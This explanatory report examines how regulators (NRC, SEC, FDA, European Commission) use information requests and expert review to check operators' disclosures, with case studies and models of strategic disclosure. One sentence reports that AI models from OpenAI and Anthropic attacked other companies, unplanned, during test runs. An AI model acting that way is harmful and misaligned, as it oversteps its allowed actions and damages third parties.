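# Regulatory information requests and expert review as checks on what a regulated party discloses

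## What information requests and expert review are for

An information request is a regulator's written demand that a regulated party answer questions or hand over documents. In an expert review, technically qualified people judge whether a submission is complete, plausible and supported by its evidence. Regulators use the two together to check disclosures from nuclear plant owners, drug manufacturers, listed companies, merging firms and, since August 2026, developers of the most capable AI models. This report calls all of these regulated parties "operators".

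Regulators need to check what a regulated party discloses because that party usually knows more than they do. Before it can act, a regulator has to find out how large a harm is, what causes it, what could reduce it, and what each remedy would do (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson 2004, *Seeking Truth for Power*). Operators usually know much of this already from their own tests, complaints from customers and workers, and running the process every day. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were dangerous, and chemical firms knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before governments did. A regulator that tries to reproduce such knowledge may fail. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory once tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times for signs of added nicotine and found nothing useful. The agency's commissioner then learned far more from inside the industry.

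Operators can also lose by sharing what they know. The better a regulator understands what a firm could do technically, the more easily it can design and justify stricter rules. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court described the difficulty of getting information from those "who best can give it" and who are "most interested in not doing so". Coglianese and colleagues add that a firm may prefer not to learn of a safer method at all, since that knowledge can bring pressure to adopt it at a cost. They argue from theory and chosen examples, which establish a motive for silence but not how often operators act on it.

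### The request cycle

Most written reviews follow similar steps. The regulated party submits a document, and specialists check it against the rules and their own technical knowledge. They send questions about anything they cannot accept as it stands. The party answers, and the specialists either close the point or ask again. The regulator then decides whether to grant the licence, let the share offering go ahead or clear the merger.

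The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes one complete review cycle in its *Filing Review Process* (2019). US law requires the staff to review every reporting company at least once every three years. Beyond that, they choose which filings to read and keep their criteria secret. Each filing goes to one of nine industry offices, whose staff know the industry, its accounting and the disclosure rules. They may read the whole document, only the financial statements, or only what it contains on a single issue. Many reviews end without any questions to the company. Otherwise, the staff send a letter of comments asking the company to explain something, correct the filing or add to it. The company generally replies to each comment, and its explanation often settles the matter. If it doesn't, the staff can write again. The SEC publishes both sides' letters no sooner than 20 business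 days after the review ends. It also warns that its review is "not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate" and that the company remains responsible for this.

The steps vary between regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sends a request for additional information (RAI) when its reviewers need more information to reach a safety finding. The FDA sends information request letters while specialists are still reviewing their part of a drug application, and uses a different kind of letter for possible deficiencies they report after finishing. An information request letter is not a decision on the drug, and under the FDA's guidance it does not pause the review deadline.

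Questions in such a cycle are routine and don't imply an accusation. The NRC handles more than 2,500 applications a year, and according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, officials regard requests for additional information (RAIs) as normal, especially when an application is complex or the regulations are unclear. The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), an instruction to staff, lists missing, incomplete, inconsistent or unclear information as the typical reasons for asking. A long record of settled questions is therefore good evidence that the procedure fixes muddled documents, but much weaker evidence that it catches deceptive ones.

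### Four defects in an answer

To keep their model simple, Coglianese and colleagues assume that a firm either discloses truthfully and fully or stays silent: they acknowledge that this leaves out selective release and spin. A reviewer has to consider those too, because a reply may contain a false statement, omit something that matters, give a true but selective account, or repeat an honest error. The first three are forms of misleading disclosure, which leaves the regulator with a false belief. An honest error has the same effect, but the operator also holds the false belief.

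When Facebook notified the European Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it falsely stated that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. It repeated the claim in reply to an information request, so the request did not correct the error. The contradiction became public in August 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with Facebook identities. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (European Commission, 2017) reports that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent", which stops short of finding a deliberate lie.

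A reviewer's questions can reveal a falsehood only if the answer contradicts something the reviewer already has, such as another page of the application, a known physical limit or a document from elsewhere. Otherwise, the reviewer just gets one more statement from the operator. The answer still has some value because it commits the operator to a precise claim, and the regulator can punish the operator later if that claim proves false.

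Information requests help most when a company has left something out. Macquarie Infrastructure, a US company, had a subsidiary that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. In 2016 the United Nations capped the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. According to *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker of the dispute that followed, the company did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents until February 2018. If a reviewer had asked directly about the cap, the company would have had to answer, refuse, or say something false, and a refusal would at least have been visible. But the reviewer would have had to think of the cap first. Agencies "must know what to ask for", as Coglianese and colleagues put it, and firms that hand over exactly what a regulator requested rarely add anything to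 it.

In the same case, the US Supreme Court distinguished an omission from a half-truth. SCOTUSblog, a site that reports on the Court, relays Justice Sotomayor's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake and either tells his parents nothing or tells them he had dessert. A manufacturer that reports nine passed tests and leaves out a failed tenth is like the child who says he had dessert. The Court held that the securities rule at issue covers an omission only if it makes some other statement misleading, so the child who said nothing would not have violated it. A reviewer can expose a selective account by asking how many tests were run and what each one showed. But a half-truth is harder to notice than a gap because each statement in it is accurate, and a reviewer who assumes the nine tests are the full set has no reason to ask about others.

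Questioning a regulated party works worst when the party is honestly mistaken. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that both companies had to admit that their software had attacked other companies, unplanned, during test runs. If a regulator had asked a developer beforehand whether its models would do this, the developer could have sincerely answered no. Repeating the question would only bring the same answer, but asking for the basis of the answer can do better. The NRC lets its staff request the inputs to an applicant's calculation, even when nothing is missing from the application, so that they can run their own. This may expose a mistake in the applicant's calculation, but it will not expose a hazard that nobody has tested for, and some operators may have avoided testing on purpose.

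Legal texts group these defects into broader categories. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires each information request to a developer of general-purpose models to warn of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". "Incorrect" can cover an honest mistake as well as a lie. Under the EU's merger rules, the European Commission can likewise fine a company for negligently giving wrong information.

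### Asking, auditing, inspecting and testing

When a regulator asks a written question, the operator writes its answer for the regulator to read. Other tools give officials more direct access to the facts.

In an audit, officials read the plant owner's working records. The NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019) describes staff examining detailed calculations and procedures that the owner has not formally submitted, either on site or through an online portal that blocks downloads. Staff also ask the owner's engineers how they used the material. Because the owner made these records for its own purposes, they are less likely to be written with the regulator in mind, though they still come from the owner. An audit does not replace a request for additional information (RAI), because anything the NRC relies on for a finding must be on the docket, the official file of the case, and staff may need an RAI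 to get it there. Audits also improve the requests, because reviewers who have seen the calculations know what to ask.

Inspectors visit the site of the activity and look at equipment and practice for themselves. Testing goes further, because the regulator, or someone working for it, measures the product. The FDA's tobacco experiments were tests of this kind, and the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is not enough, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A test result depends on the regulator's skill, access and choice of hypothesis rather than on the operator's candour, and the FDA's chemists spent weeks pursuing a wrong hypothesis. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that where firms already hold the information, government should try to replicate it only as a last resort. That is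 sound advice on cost, but it relies on the regulator having some way to tell whether what the firms hand over is right.

### Voluntary requests and requests with penalties

US agencies can compel disclosure only where Congress has authorised it, and the FDA had no general subpoena power when it was preparing its tobacco rules. In EU antitrust procedure, the Commission can ask for information "by simple request or by decision", according to Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction for certain AI systems. The recipient of a simple request need not reply, but the Commission can fine it if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. When the Commission asks by formal decision, it can also fine the recipient for an incomplete answer.

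Besides facing possible fines, applicants are under pressure to answer a regulator's questions because not answering can keep them from getting approval. The NRC, for example, can deny an application if the applicant does not respond within 30 days or another period the agency sets.

| Field | Regulator | Name of the request | What a missing or defective answer can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | NRC | Request for additional information (RAI) | Denial of the application if no answer comes in time |
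| Drug approval | FDA | Information request (IR) | Reviewers lack material they need while the review clock runs |
| Securities filings | SEC | Staff comment, in a comment letter | Further comments; a share offering waits until the company has resolved them |
| Merger control | European Commission | Request for information | Fine of up to 1% of turnover for incorrect or misleading information |
| AI regulation | European Commission, through its AI Office | Request for information | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |

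The AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose AI models wait for a licence, so a developer loses little by delaying its answer to an information request. Its incentive to answer promptly therefore depends on the fines and on the Commission's readiness to impose them.

### What the check needs

A regulator can learn the truth by asking only if the operator has a reason to answer truthfully. The threat of a fine is an obvious reason, but it does not guarantee a truthful answer. EU law already allowed fines of up to 1% of turnover when Facebook gave its wrong answer in 2014.

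The regulator also needs a reviewer who can spot a defect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has conceded that this is getting harder for AI, saying in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* that the models are so advanced that assessing them takes a very high level of expertise and enough time. The Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and can draw on recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

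Finally, the reviewer needs evidence to compare with the answer, preferably evidence the operator does not control. In the WhatsApp case, public evidence contradicting Facebook's answer emerged almost two years after the Commission cleared the merger. The clearance survived because officials had also assessed the merger assuming that Facebook could match the accounts, and still found no competition problem. A regulator can protect itself this way against an answer it cannot verify, provided its decision would be the same whether the answer is true or false.

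## How a written review runs in nuclear licensing

The NRC publishes the questions it sends to applicants, except for confidential passages, so an outsider can follow a review almost question by question. It also publishes LIC-115, its 2021 instruction to staff on how to write those questions. Applications range from a request to change one limit at a running plant to a plan for a new reactor, which can be up to 12,000 pages long, according to the NRC's *Comments on the U.S. Government Accountability Office Draft Report GAO-17-344*.

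### From application to draft question

NRC staff start with an acceptance review to check whether the application contains enough information for specialists to begin work. If it doesn't, the NRC can deny the application or let it wait while the applicant sends more. Even after the NRC accepts an application, the specialists may find that they need more information to reach a decision.

A project manager then runs the schedule, and specialists in fields such as structures, materials and fire protection each take a part of the application. They work from Standard Review Plans, which describe what to check and which methods the NRC accepts. The NRC expects each specialist to draft the safety evaluation, the document that will record the agency's findings, before sending any questions. Where the specialist cannot support a finding, the draft has what LIC-115 calls a "hole", and the specialist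 uses a request for additional information (RAI) to ask for whatever would fill it. Drafting first discourages idle questions, but it may also narrow the review, because a specialist filling holes in a draft has less reason to ask about anything the draft omits.

The specialist's branch chief checks the question and the draft evaluation behind it. The project manager edits the question, and a licensing branch chief approves it. NRC lawyers also read questions about early site permits and about combined licences, which let a company build and operate a plant.

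The applicant first sees the question as a draft. The project manager asks whether the applicant can answer within 30 days, whether it wants a call to clarify the wording, and whether the draft reveals anything confidential. On the call, staff can explain what they want to know and reword the question, but the applicant may not try out an answer. Any discussion of the technical substance must take place in a public meeting or public call, so the applicant cannot find out in private which reply would satisfy the reviewer.

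The formal RAI normally follows within five business days of the call. Applicants usually get 30 days to reply. The two branch chiefs can agree to up to 60 days, and division managers must approve anything longer.

### What a question must contain

LIC-115 divides every RAI into three parts:

1. The regulatory basis: the rule the applicant has to meet, and any guidance on how to meet it.
2. The issue: the place in the application where the problem lies, and why the text there falls short.
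3. The request: the specific information that would settle the matter.

The question should also explain what is at stake for safety. Staff should not ask for anything already on the docket, for general knowledge that the technical community can verify, or for a whole report when one passage would do. They also should not reopen matters that the NRC has already approved for all plants.

The instruction includes a model question about a plant whose owner wanted to change its licence. The owner had left eleven radioactive isotopes out of its estimate of airborne radioactivity in the area where workers handle fuel. The question cites, as its regulatory basis, rules on describing radioactive materials and on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. It then identifies the section of the application and states the problem: "It is unclear why some of these radionuclides would not be contributors".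 It adds that high concentrations could expose workers to more radiation and complicate refuelling, and asks the owner to explain its assumptions and how it decided that the isotopes would be absent.

Two of the eleven isotopes, barium-137m and praseodymium-144, keep forming in the stored fuel as longer-lived isotopes decay. Caesium-137, which produces the barium, has a half-life of about 30 years. An engineer might overlook this continued production because all eleven isotopes have half-lives of less than three hours and could be expected to decay away before the fuel reaches the storage pool. The reviewer probably had it in mind, since the question refers to the expected contents of the pool and to "related radionuclides" that the owner did include. LIC-115 uses the question to teach drafting and gives no reply. Replying only that the isotopes are short-lived would not have resolved the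 issue. The owner would have had to address the isotopes that produce them or correct its estimate.

Staff can use a request for confirmation of information, a kind of RAI that the applicant can usually answer with yes or no. In one LIC-115 example, the main text of a licence renewal application gives one number of stress cycles for a metal fatigue analysis, and a calculation it cites gives another. The reviewer asks the applicant to confirm the number in the calculation. The wording tells the applicant what answer staff expect, so such a request is suitable only for something staff have already seen. The NRC limits it to simple facts in which staff already have high confidence.

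### Answers, audits and second rounds

When the written answer arrives, the specialist works it into the draft safety evaluation. If information is still missing, the specialist can propose another question, but LIC-115 tells staff to make every effort to keep each technical branch to one round of questions per application. Division managers must agree to a second round, and before they do, staff must discuss whether a call, a public meeting or an audit would work better. LIC-115 also says that the goal of a single round should not interfere with safety and that long or complex applications may need more.

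If a finding depends on a calculation that staff saw in an audit, they send a request for additional information (RAI) asking for a summary of the calculation or confirmation of a single figure. The applicant can also amend its application on its own initiative, in which case staff don't need to send an RAI.

NRC staff now use audits to resolve many of the questions they used to send in writing as requests for additional information (RAIs). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, applied in May 2025 for a permit to build a reactor at its Clinch River site. The NRC reports that its staff resolved most of their audit questions on the application during the audit and issued RAIs only for the rest. They extended the audit by a week, to 30 March 2026, for questions they had not turned into RAIs.

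In an audit, staff can talk through a calculation with the engineers who made it, which is often faster than exchanging letters, but the public learns less. LIC-115 describes RAIs as a way to inform the public about issues in an application. Under LIC-115, each RAI should be clear enough for an outsider to see what is missing and why it matters. When staff settle a question in an audit, the audit summary may describe it only in general terms.

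The review ends with the final safety evaluation, for which staff need "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection of public health and safety, a lower standard than zero risk. The evaluation does not have to cite the RAIs or the answers, so a reader who wants to know which findings depend on the applicant's word may have to compare it with the letters.

### The duty to be complete and accurate

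A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires that the information applicants and plant owners give the NRC be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A parallel rule, 10 CFR 52.6, covers design certifications (NRC approvals of standard reactor designs) and the other licences in Part 52. Under 50.9, an owner that identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety must also notify the NRC, even if nobody has asked for it. Owners submit licence amendments under oath or affirmation, and false statements can lead to prosecution, as they did over the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

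Questioning works only if reviewers know what to ask for, and this duty addresses that weakness. An applicant can break the rule by leaving out a material fact even if no reviewer raised the subject. The NRC still has to discover the omission before it can enforce the rule, so 50.9 does more to deter and punish omissions than to detect them.

Reviewers rarely invoke the duty when they ask a question. LIC-115 directs them not to cite 50.9 or 52.6 as the regulatory basis of an RAI unless their managers and the agency's lawyers agree. In effect, reviewers use ordinary RAIs to get missing information, and a reviewer who suspects deception has to raise it elsewhere.

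Under 10 CFR 2.108, the NRC can deny a licence application without proving deception if the applicant fails to answer an RAI in time. In January 2022 it denied an application from Oklo, a US company that wanted to build a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. Oklo had applied in March 2020, and the NRC had accepted the application for review that summer. A year and a half later, the agency concluded that Oklo had still not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which systems and components mattered for safety.

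The NRC denied the application "without prejudice", which left Oklo free to submit a new one. It had not found that Aurora was unsafe or that Oklo had misled anyone. The case shows why the burden of proof matters in a written review. Oklo needed a licence and the NRC did not have to give it one, so staff could stop asking questions and refuse. LIC-115, written a few months earlier, similarly says that staff conducting audits are not responsible for building the applicant's technical case through their questions.

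### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the procedure in 2017, after the NRC's Inspector General raised concerns about the time and resources RAIs took. GAO found that the NRC's offices had broadly similar guidance, but none specifically tracked how many RAIs it issued, so there was no full count for the previous five years. The plant owners and other licensees GAO interviewed were generally satisfied and praised the NRC's willingness to talk. Their common complaints were that they and the NRC had different ideas of what an application should contain, and that NRC staff sometimes departed from the agency's guidance. GAO made no recommendations and noted that NRC offices were already updating their guidance.

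Licensees' satisfaction is good evidence that the questions were tolerable, but it can't show how well the questions found errors. GAO asked about guidance, numbers, strengths and weaknesses, but did not check a sample of answers against the facts.

Four years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Use of Requests for Additional Information* (2021) examined RAIs in one area, the storage of spent nuclear fuel, and called their use there "effective and efficient". The responsible division had completed all of its safety evaluations within its three-year target in both 2019 and 2020. Meeting that target shows that the reviews were on time, but not whether they missed anything.

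The auditors asked 25 project managers and technical reviewers in one division whether staff should issue an RAI about something that the regulations require but that has little effect on safety. Sixty percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 16 percent were unsure. Some project managers thought that reviewers asked certain questions out of curiosity. The sample is too small and narrow to show much about the NRC as a whole, but the answers suggest that whether an applicant has to explain a minor gap could depend on who reads the application.

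LIC-115, which the reactor office revised that August, cites the audit and explains when staff should ask for more information. If the applicant has not addressed a requirement at all, staff should ask, even when the risk is low. If the applicant has addressed it and the reviewer only wants more detail, a low risk may be a reason not to ask. In one example, an owner wants to test its containment for leaks less often, using an NRC-approved method, and mentions that its emergency equipment reduces the risk further. The reviewer would like a figure for that reduction. LIC-115 advises that the question may not be warranted, because the answer would hardly affect the conclusion.

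### The dispute over the burden of questions

The industry has long argued that the NRC asks too much. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, made its most detailed case in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), to which reactor vendors and power companies contributed. The report counts the questions and audits in nine reviews of standard reactor designs up to November 2017, and gives the NRC's review costs for seven of them.

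| Design | Year of application | Questions | Audits | Review cost (millions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1987 | 2,317 | 5 | 32.1 |
| System 80+ | 1989 | 532 | 10 | 24.1 |
| AP600 | 1992 | 5,005 | 15 | 41.0 |
| AP1000 | 2002 | 7,022 | 34 | 55.4 |
| ESBWR | 2005 | 7,345 | 33 | 78.4 |
| U.S. EPR (suspended 2015) | 2007 | 8,055 | 50 | 90.6 |
| U.S. APWR (unfinished) | 2007 | 9,044 | 41 | 94.8, to April 2015 |
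| APR1400 (unfinished) | 2014 | 2,378 | 29 | not given |
| NuScale (first 11 months) | 2016 | 1,111 | 22 | not given |

For each question, applicants pay the NRC for its reviewers' hours and their own engineers for writing the answer. NuScale, which was seeking approval for a small modular reactor, had paid the NRC about $28 million after 14 months and expected to pay $55–65 million in total, compared with the NRC's original forecast of $40 million. The institute considered the cost excessive for a design with a third of the safety systems of a large reactor.

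It also objected that staff had asked for information even after agreeing on a clarification call that it was already in the application. Some RAIs cited only a general rule about what an application must contain, so the applicant had to guess what would satisfy the reviewer. Others cited the duty of completeness and accuracy, which the institute read as an accusation of deliberate misstatement. Applicants could wait months to hear whether an answer was good enough. Complaints about the questions continued into 2025. When President Trump signed a set of nuclear orders that May, the chief executive of Constellation, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, said "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones", as NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported.

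The institute's figures show that reviews became more expensive and involved more questions, but they are weaker evidence that the extra questions were unnecessary. The institute argues that applications are of similar quality because companies copy recently approved ones and follow quality programmes that the NRC has reviewed, but it does not measure that quality. It also does not count how many of the questions led to a correction, which one would need to know to call them wasteful. By its own inflation-adjusted figures, the most expensive review cost just under four times as much as the cheapest and about three times as much as the earliest, so its claim that costs rose more than fourfold is slightly too high. Its description of a new design as "demonstrably safer" assumes part of what the review is meant to establish.

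Fewer questions do not necessarily mean lower costs. From 2015 the NRC made more use of audits, and the number of requests for additional information fell well below what NuScale had forecast. The Nuclear Energy Institute concedes that costs did not fall too. NuScale spent about $5 million supporting audits, some of which went beyond their planned scope. If reviewers need a certain amount of understanding before they can sign a finding, limiting the number of written requests may only change how they get it.

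The NRC makes its side of the argument mostly in its instructions to staff. It began issuing new guidance on RAIs for reactor applications in 2016, and LIC-115 incorporates several of the industry's points. Questions need a specific regulatory basis, managers have to approve repeat rounds, and staff may not casually cite the completeness rule. But the agency does not concede the central point, which is that staff may ask for the inputs they need to run their own calculations. LIC-115 also treats an unresponsive first answer as a reason to ask again.

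### Deadlines and fee caps since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which instructs the NRC to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. The agency is to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on applications to keep an existing one running. PolicyRisk's *NRC Makeover*, a summary of the order, says the deadlines should be paused only for "applicant failure".

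The NRC shortened its schedules the same day, but as of December 2026 it had not made the deadlines binding. Its *Generic Schedules* leaves that to "a future rulemaking". For now, staff have 18 months to complete the safety evaluation for a new reactor and 12 months for most licence amendments and renewals. These periods start once the NRC accepts the application. The order is stricter because its deadlines start earlier, at the first required step in the process, and run to the final decision.

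These are large cuts. NuScale's first design review had a 42-month schedule, and the equivalent review now has 18 months. At the time of the Inspector General's audit, the target for spent fuel storage reviews was three years. It is now 18 months for a new licence and 12 for an amendment. An applicant that takes 60 days to answer a question uses up about a twentieth of a 42-month review but a ninth of an 18-month one. Two such answers in sequence would take a third of a 12-month review, not counting the time staff need to read them. Staff can still ask follow-up questions, but they have to send the first ones early.

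Fee caps add to the pressure. The NRC's *Fee Schedules Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), a rule in force since 17 August 2026, limits what the agency can charge for a review. According to the NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), an instruction to staff, the limit for applications accepted from 1 October 2026 is the lower of the standard cap for that type of application and the agency's own estimate for the case. If staff expect a review to cost more than the standard cap, they have to plan from the outset how to avoid or limit the overrun.

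The NRC can raise a fee cap only for applicant failure. This is a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have avoided, that the NRC did not cause, and that will substantially delay the review or require significantly more resources. The NRC lists incomplete, poor or late answers to RAIs as a possible example, which gives applicants a new financial reason to answer properly the first time. Before the caps, applicants already paid for the extra reviewer hours that an evasive answer required, but now staff must show that all three conditions hold before they can charge more than the cap.

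If a second question is needed because the first was unclear, the applicant does not pay for the overrun. The same seems to apply when a reviewer thinks of something new after reading a good answer. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, pointed out that the proposed rule named no other source of money for overruns, and that the laws governing the NRC do not provide one. The caps do not forbid staff to ask again, and staff are instructed not to compromise the independence, quality or rigour of a review. But the caps give managers, who already have to approve second rounds, a budgetary reason to refuse them. That could spare applicants the idle questions they complain about, but it could also discourage questions that occur to a reviewer only when an answer looks odd.

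Other changes in 2026 affect how much staff can ask. In March the NRC said it would finish the order's required rules by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). One of them, published on 3 November, sets strict completion dates for hearings in which outsiders contest a licence. It also no longer requires NRC staff to provide a file of documents for the hearing, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A rule from October lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Critics told the NRC that this could weaken independent review, partly because some of the data may be classified. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the agency replied it would still evaluate every application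 itself.

Early results show that the NRC can work faster. It completed the review for a further licence renewal at the Robinson plant in less than 12 months, a record for that type of review, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). But Robinson is an existing plant with decades of operating records, so its review is little evidence of how the schedule will suit a new design. The review's speed also doesn't show whether staff left out a question they would once have asked.

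Shorter schedules make experienced reviewers more important, because they are better able to write a question that needs no follow-up. The NRC has been losing these reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts, FedScoop reported. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, notes that the executive order also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of expert advisers, to the minimum needed to meet its legal duties. The order allows the NRC to add staff for licensing new reactors, but new recruits will need time to learn to recognize a suspicious answer.

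## When an operator has reason to answer truthfully

A reviewer needs less skill at spotting false answers if operators have good reasons not to give them. Economists have studied two such reasons. Operators with good results want to show them, which makes the others' silence look suspicious, and an operator that lies may be punished for it later.

### How silence gives an operator away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even when no law requires it. Economists call this result unravelling, and it applies equally to operators dealing with a regulator.

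Suppose five operators have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it by handing over its test records. The regulator knows the five scores, but not which operator has which. It therefore gives every silent operator the average score of the silent group. Each operator wants the regulator to believe it is as safe as possible.

| Operators still silent | Score the regulator gives each of them | Operators that gain by disclosing |
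|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

If everyone is silent, the regulator rates them all at 60, which underrates the two safest operators. They disclose, and the average of the remaining three falls to 40. The operator with 60 now does better by disclosing too. That leaves two silent operators with an average of 30, so the one with 40 also discloses. The least safe operator can stay silent, but the regulator already knows its score. In practice the operators don't have to go through these rounds, because each can work out the outcome in advance.

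The argument needs four conditions:

1. The operator can prove what it discloses, so it can withhold a result but cannot fake one.
2. The regulator knows that the operator has the result.
3. Disclosure costs the operator little.
4. The regulator treats silence as bad news.

The process can stop early if disclosure harms the operator. Suppose that disclosing is equivalent to losing 15 points, perhaps because the records contain trade secrets. The operators with 60, 80 and 100 still disclose. But the operator with 40 would end up with 25 if it disclosed, and it can get 30 by staying silent alongside the operator with 20. The regulator can then no longer distinguish between these two operators, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

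Treating an operator's silence as bad news is also useful only if the regulator can act on its suspicion, as the NRC could with Oklo. A regulator that has to prove a hazard before intervening may draw the same conclusion but be unable to act on it.

### When the regulator cannot tell whether a test took place

The second condition often fails, because an operator that hands over no test result may not have one. An operator with a bad result can therefore withhold it and pass for one that never ran the test, a problem the accounting researcher Ronald Dye analyzed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

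In a simple version of his model, operators' safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each operator holds evidence of its own safety with probability p, and otherwise knows no more than the regulator. An operator with evidence can disclose it or keep silent, but one without evidence can only keep silent and cannot prove that it has none.

Operators with evidence will disclose it if their safety is above some threshold x and hide it if it is below. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of operator. A fraction 1 − p of all operators have no evidence, and their average safety is 1/2. A fraction p·x have evidence and hide it, and their average safety is x/2. The regulator's best estimate for a silent operator is the average over both:

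estimate = [(1 − p)·1/2 + p·x·x/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

An operator exactly at the threshold gets the same rating whether it discloses or not, so this estimate must equal x. Multiplying out gives

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability p that an operator has evidence | Threshold x, also the regulator's estimate for silent operators | Share of silent operators that are hiding a result |
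|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |

When nearly every operator has run the test, only the worst results stay hidden, and the regulator can be fairly sure that a silent operator is hiding one. When half have run it, an operator can hide any result below 0.41, and most silent operators have no result to hide. The regulator's estimate of safety is correct on average for the silent group but wrong for almost every operator in it. At p = 0.9, it rates them all at 0.24. Those hiding a result have an average safety of 0.12, so the regulator rates them at twice their true average, and it rates the untested ones at less than half of theirs.

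A regulator can therefore learn more from an operator's silence if it first establishes which tests the operator has run. It could require a particular test, which brings p close to 1, or ask for a full list of tests before asking for any results. An operator can still leave a test off the list, but it would then be making a false statement, when before it could have stayed silent.

A regulator that makes testing visible without making it compulsory can weaken an operator's reason to test. With p = 0.9 and hidden tests, an operator gets a rating of 0.24 if it stays untested and can expect about 0.53 if it tests and discloses only a good result, so it has a strong reason to test. If the regulator can see who has tested, unravelling forces every tested operator to disclose, and their average rating is 0.5. The regulator also gives 0.5 to an operator it knows to be untested, so testing brings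 no gain and any cost is a reason to skip it. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this incentive to remain ignorant in 1985. The model leaves out other reasons for testing, such as finding a fault before it injures a customer, but it suggests that a regulator should require the important tests as well as ask about them. A requirement cannot help where nobody knows how to run the test that matters, as may happen with frontier AI models.

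### Claims that nobody can prove

Many answers to a regulator come with no proof. A developer may write that its engineers know of no way to do something, or a plant owner may write that it considered an alternative and found it impractical. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists call them cheap talk, because the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

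If an operator always wants the regulator to think it safer, cheap talk conveys nothing. Every operator, safe or not, would use whatever wording raised the regulator's estimate, and the regulator would learn to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel showed that some information gets through when the two sides' interests partly agree. For instance, a plant owner may want lighter rules than the regulator would choose, but not rules so light that its plant has an accident.

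Suppose safety again lies between 0 and 1, and the operator wants the regulator's estimate to exceed the truth by b. The operator can then credibly report only a range. If there are two ranges, "low" and "high", divided at c, the regulator's estimate is the midpoint of the reported range, either c/2 or (1 + c)/2. An operator whose safety is exactly c must find both reports equally good, so its preferred estimate, c + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints. This gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

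With b = 0.1, operators below 0.3 say "low" and the regulator assumes 0.15, while the rest say "high" and the regulator assumes 0.65. No finer report is credible. At b = 0.01, up to seven ranges are possible, and at b = 0.25 or above the regulator learns nothing. So a reviewer who receives a precise but unprovable figure from an operator with much to gain should treat it as a vague one. The same statement can be more informative when it comes from an operator with less at stake.

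### Silence and complexity in the laboratory

Unravelling also requires regulators to be sceptical enough about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game much like the five-operator example. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

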